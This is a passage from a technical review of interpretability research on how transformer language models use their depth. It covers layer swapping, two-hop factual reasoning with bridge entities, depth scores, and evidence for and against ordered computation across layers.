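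This account predicts that a layer should work with states from its own stage but not with states from another. Results at the early boundary fit this well. Most layers in LLaMA-7B need a state from above layer 2, and in one study accuracy collapsed when a repeated block crossed a sharp change at layer 6. Accuracy does not collapse this way at the boundary between the second and third stages, near the middle of the stack, where swapping or deleting layers has only mild effects. So probably either the change there is gradual or the two stages share a format.

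The evidence for "ensembling" is also fairly weak. In the "-ing" test on GPT-2 XL, classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used a single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top choice. But a classifier with more inputs would usually do better anyway, and a yes-or-no test on one suffix is easier than predicting the token.

A different measurement puts the mid-stack change somewhat higher. The stream at each position begins as the current token but has to end as a prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded the states of Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and checked whether the five closest tokens included the current token or the next one. The balance shifts from the current token to the next at around layer 17 of 26. In one passage, the state at "musical" decodes as "musical"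 up to layer 20 and as "instrument" from layer 21, a plausible guess although the text continues with "chord". The depth of the shift varies between tokens, and many states in between decode to neither word.

This agrees with the view that the upper part prepares the output, but it doesn't explain why the upper layers tolerate substitution. Lys and colleagues measured which words a state resembles, and they didn't change any layer's input in the trained models. They did train 12-layer models in which one layer received a weakened copy of the old stream in its running total. Weakening the stream helped most at the first layer and second most at the last, whereas it should have helped most near the middle if leftover information about the current token got in the way of the transition. A version that learned where to weaken the stream also learned to do so at the last layer, with gains of about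 half a point or less on most tests.

### Harder problems and deeper layers

The remaining account is that some layers depend on the results of others. For example, a model might look up one fact in a lower layer and use it to look up a second fact in a higher one. Swapping the two layers would then ruin the answer, even if the swap had little effect on ordinary text. Multi-step problems are the natural place to look for this kind of dependence.

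Csordás and colleagues reasoned that harder problems should use more of the stack, because a transformer has no way to return to a lower layer within one pass. They skipped each layer $\ell$ at earlier tokens, measured its effect $e_\ell$ on later ones, and calculated the average depth of the important layers:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The depth score didn't rise with difficulty level on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, whose questions chain facts together. The comparison used 20 examples per level.

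A few extra steps might not show up in this score. Suppose layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model each have an importance of 1 and the others 0.1, which gives a score of 24.1. If hard problems raised the importance of layers 41 to 45 to 0.5, the score would rise only to 25.0. The score also includes only effects on later tokens. If the model retrieves the last fact at the position where it predicts the answer, the layers that do so mainly change the next token, so the score would largely leave out their effect.

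They also looked at individual problems. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic question, later steps of the calculation didn't use later layers. This is better evidence against ordered steps in arithmetic, because it doesn't depend on an average over layers. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* The model reads a story such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and completes "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories contain 2 to 10 relationships, and every answer is a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it emerged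 several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

Curth and colleagues call the evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited. An answer could also emerge earlier because it is easier for the model to guess. But in their second method, they replace the state at one word with its state from a slightly different story, and the results suggest that models generally use more layers to combine information when the story is longer. The extra layers were mostly lower ones, so the combining started earlier rather than ending later, which could leave a depth score unchanged or even lower it.

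*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) instead marks the depth at which certain averages cross a threshold, such as the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. According to Curth and colleagues, it found that difficulty had no systematic effect on relative depth across HellaSwag, GSM8K and competition mathematics. These averages cover all the tokens of an answer, most of which may need no reasoning.

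Training can change how a model uses its depth. Curth and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptive depth in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the family stories, especially when they didn't try to preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect on individual examples. So the architecture allows ordered steps, but ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage them.

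### A deep model as a stretched shallow one

If extra layers allowed longer chains of steps, a deep model should contain states that a shallow one never reaches. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $W$ to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error

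$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_\ell - W h^{1.5B}_m \rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_\ell \rVert}$$

The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a state halfway up the small model best predicts a state halfway up the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This fits the finding that Llama 2 models of different depths tolerate losing about the same percentage of their layers.

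The match doesn't fully support the conclusion. The map compares accumulated states, which contain much the same information about the text in any competent model. An intermediate result that the large model computes for a few tokens would take up a small part of its state and add little to the average error. The position of the best match also doesn't show how good that match is. A large model could do everything the small one does, at the same relative depth, and also do something new that no linear map can predict. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models because the maps took 80 GPU-days to train.

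Depth does seem to help. Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones scored higher even after accounting for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. This gain could come from refining in smaller steps or from longer chains of ordered steps.

### Evidence for two ordered steps

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked directly for intermediate results. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that the performer is John Lennon, who is the bridge between the two facts, and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because it could answer them correctly without taking both steps.

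They then took the state at one token, inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents, and checked whether the description named John Lennon or Yoko Ono. For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, at the end of the first fact | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
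| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears first on average, as ordered steps would require. The gap is wide in most models but less than four layers in Llama 3 70B. The averages include only questions where the name could be read out, which for the bridge was 46–75% of them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar sequence, in which evidence for the bridge is strong by layer 5 and the probability of the answer rises only after that.

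Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they find the bridge too late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact. To test this, they ran each question twice, and in the second run they replaced a token's state at a lower layer with its state from a higher layer in the first run. The layers in between therefore ran twice at that position, much as in Ng's repeated blocks. For 32–66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

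That success rate is probably too generous. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and a question counted as a success if any one of them worked. Questions the model already answered correctly scored 100% because only one pair had to leave the answer intact. In failed questions, the bridge appeared later in Llama 3 8B, at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

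*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* gives independent support for the idea that a fact's location matters. As models learned more two-step questions, their capacity was consistent with having to store each fact twice to answer without writing out the intermediate answer. When they wrote out the intermediate answer, they didn't need the second copy. A model that writes down "John Lennon" can look up his spouse in its lower layers on the next pass, but it can't return to those layers within a single pass.

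The most direct evidence that a model uses the bridge comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that often stand for recognisable concepts, and used it to find features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas ones. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

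A hidden state that merely happened to contain "Texas" wouldn't have this effect, so the model must use the bridge, at least in part, to choose the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the two steps. They say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are its successes. This example therefore shows that ordered steps exist, but not how common they are.

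### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models always work through the facts in order in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied the same read-out method to MQuAKE questions with up to four steps and found the expected order on two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge appeared at the question's subject at layer 5.6.

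The older results also give weak evidence of this. At the last token, the answer appeared before the bridge in three of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested. This doesn't rule out ordered steps, because the bridge was already present at an earlier position, but it suggests that the model need not copy the whole bridge to the last token before the answer appears there.

Liu and colleagues propose that the lower MLPs recall many loosely related facts at once, at several positions, and that attention in higher layers selects the relevant ones. The model could then recall an answer before the steps that would justify it. The effect is less clear in their other model, GPT-J-6B, where the first bridge at the subject still came well before the final answer on four-step questions. Only 42 of those questions met the requirement that the model correctly answer the whole question and each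 step.

Shortcuts could also produce the inversion. Liu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model answered them correctly, while Biran and colleagues also excluded those with an easy shortcut. If a model often guesses the answers to long MQuAKE questions from a few words, we wouldn't expect its depth score on that dataset to rise with the number of steps. This possibility weakens the evidence against ordered steps from the flat score that Csordás and colleagues found there.

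### How tolerance and order can both hold

A small rise in average loss can come from large rises at a few tokens. Suppose 1 token in 100 depends on a strict order of layers, and a substitution cuts the correct token's probability to a twentieth of what it was. The loss at that token rises by 3, but the average rises by only 0.03. The average rises by roughly that much when a middle layer of LLaMA-7B reads a state seven layers old. The measured rise could therefore come from slight damage at every token or from the failure of a rare kind of reasoning.

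Most of the mild interventions also preserve the order of distant layers. In Llama 2 13B, the bridge and the answer appear about nine layers apart. Swapping two neighbours, or letting one layer read a state one layer old, would rarely reverse steps so far apart. Running layers in parallel pairs would also keep the steps in order, because the pairs still run one after another. Layers can therefore be nearly independent of their neighbours and still depend on much lower layers. The horizon test in GPT-2 XL is consistent with this, since limiting layers to the ten most recent updates did heavy damage.

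Larger changes can break such chains. Reversing the middle layers of Llama 2 hurt mathematics and science questions first, as one would expect if the layers carried out ordered steps, though skipping the same layers hurt them too. In Llama 2 7B, pairing layers 10 to 13 as well as those above them lowered the MMLU score by about ten points. Biran and colleagues first detected important information moving to the last token at around layer 13 of the same model. One would expect order to matter there, but the overlap may be a coincidence, because MMLU isn't a test of two-step questions.

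Two-step questions would allow a better test. One could reverse a block of layers that spans both steps, then test separately whether the model can still output each fact and whether it can still combine them. If each fact remains correct in 90% of cases, independently of the other, about 81% of the combined answers should remain correct. A much lower figure would mean that the reversal had disrupted the order of the steps as well as the facts. In that case, swapping only neighbouring layers within the block should do far less harm to the combined answers. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.
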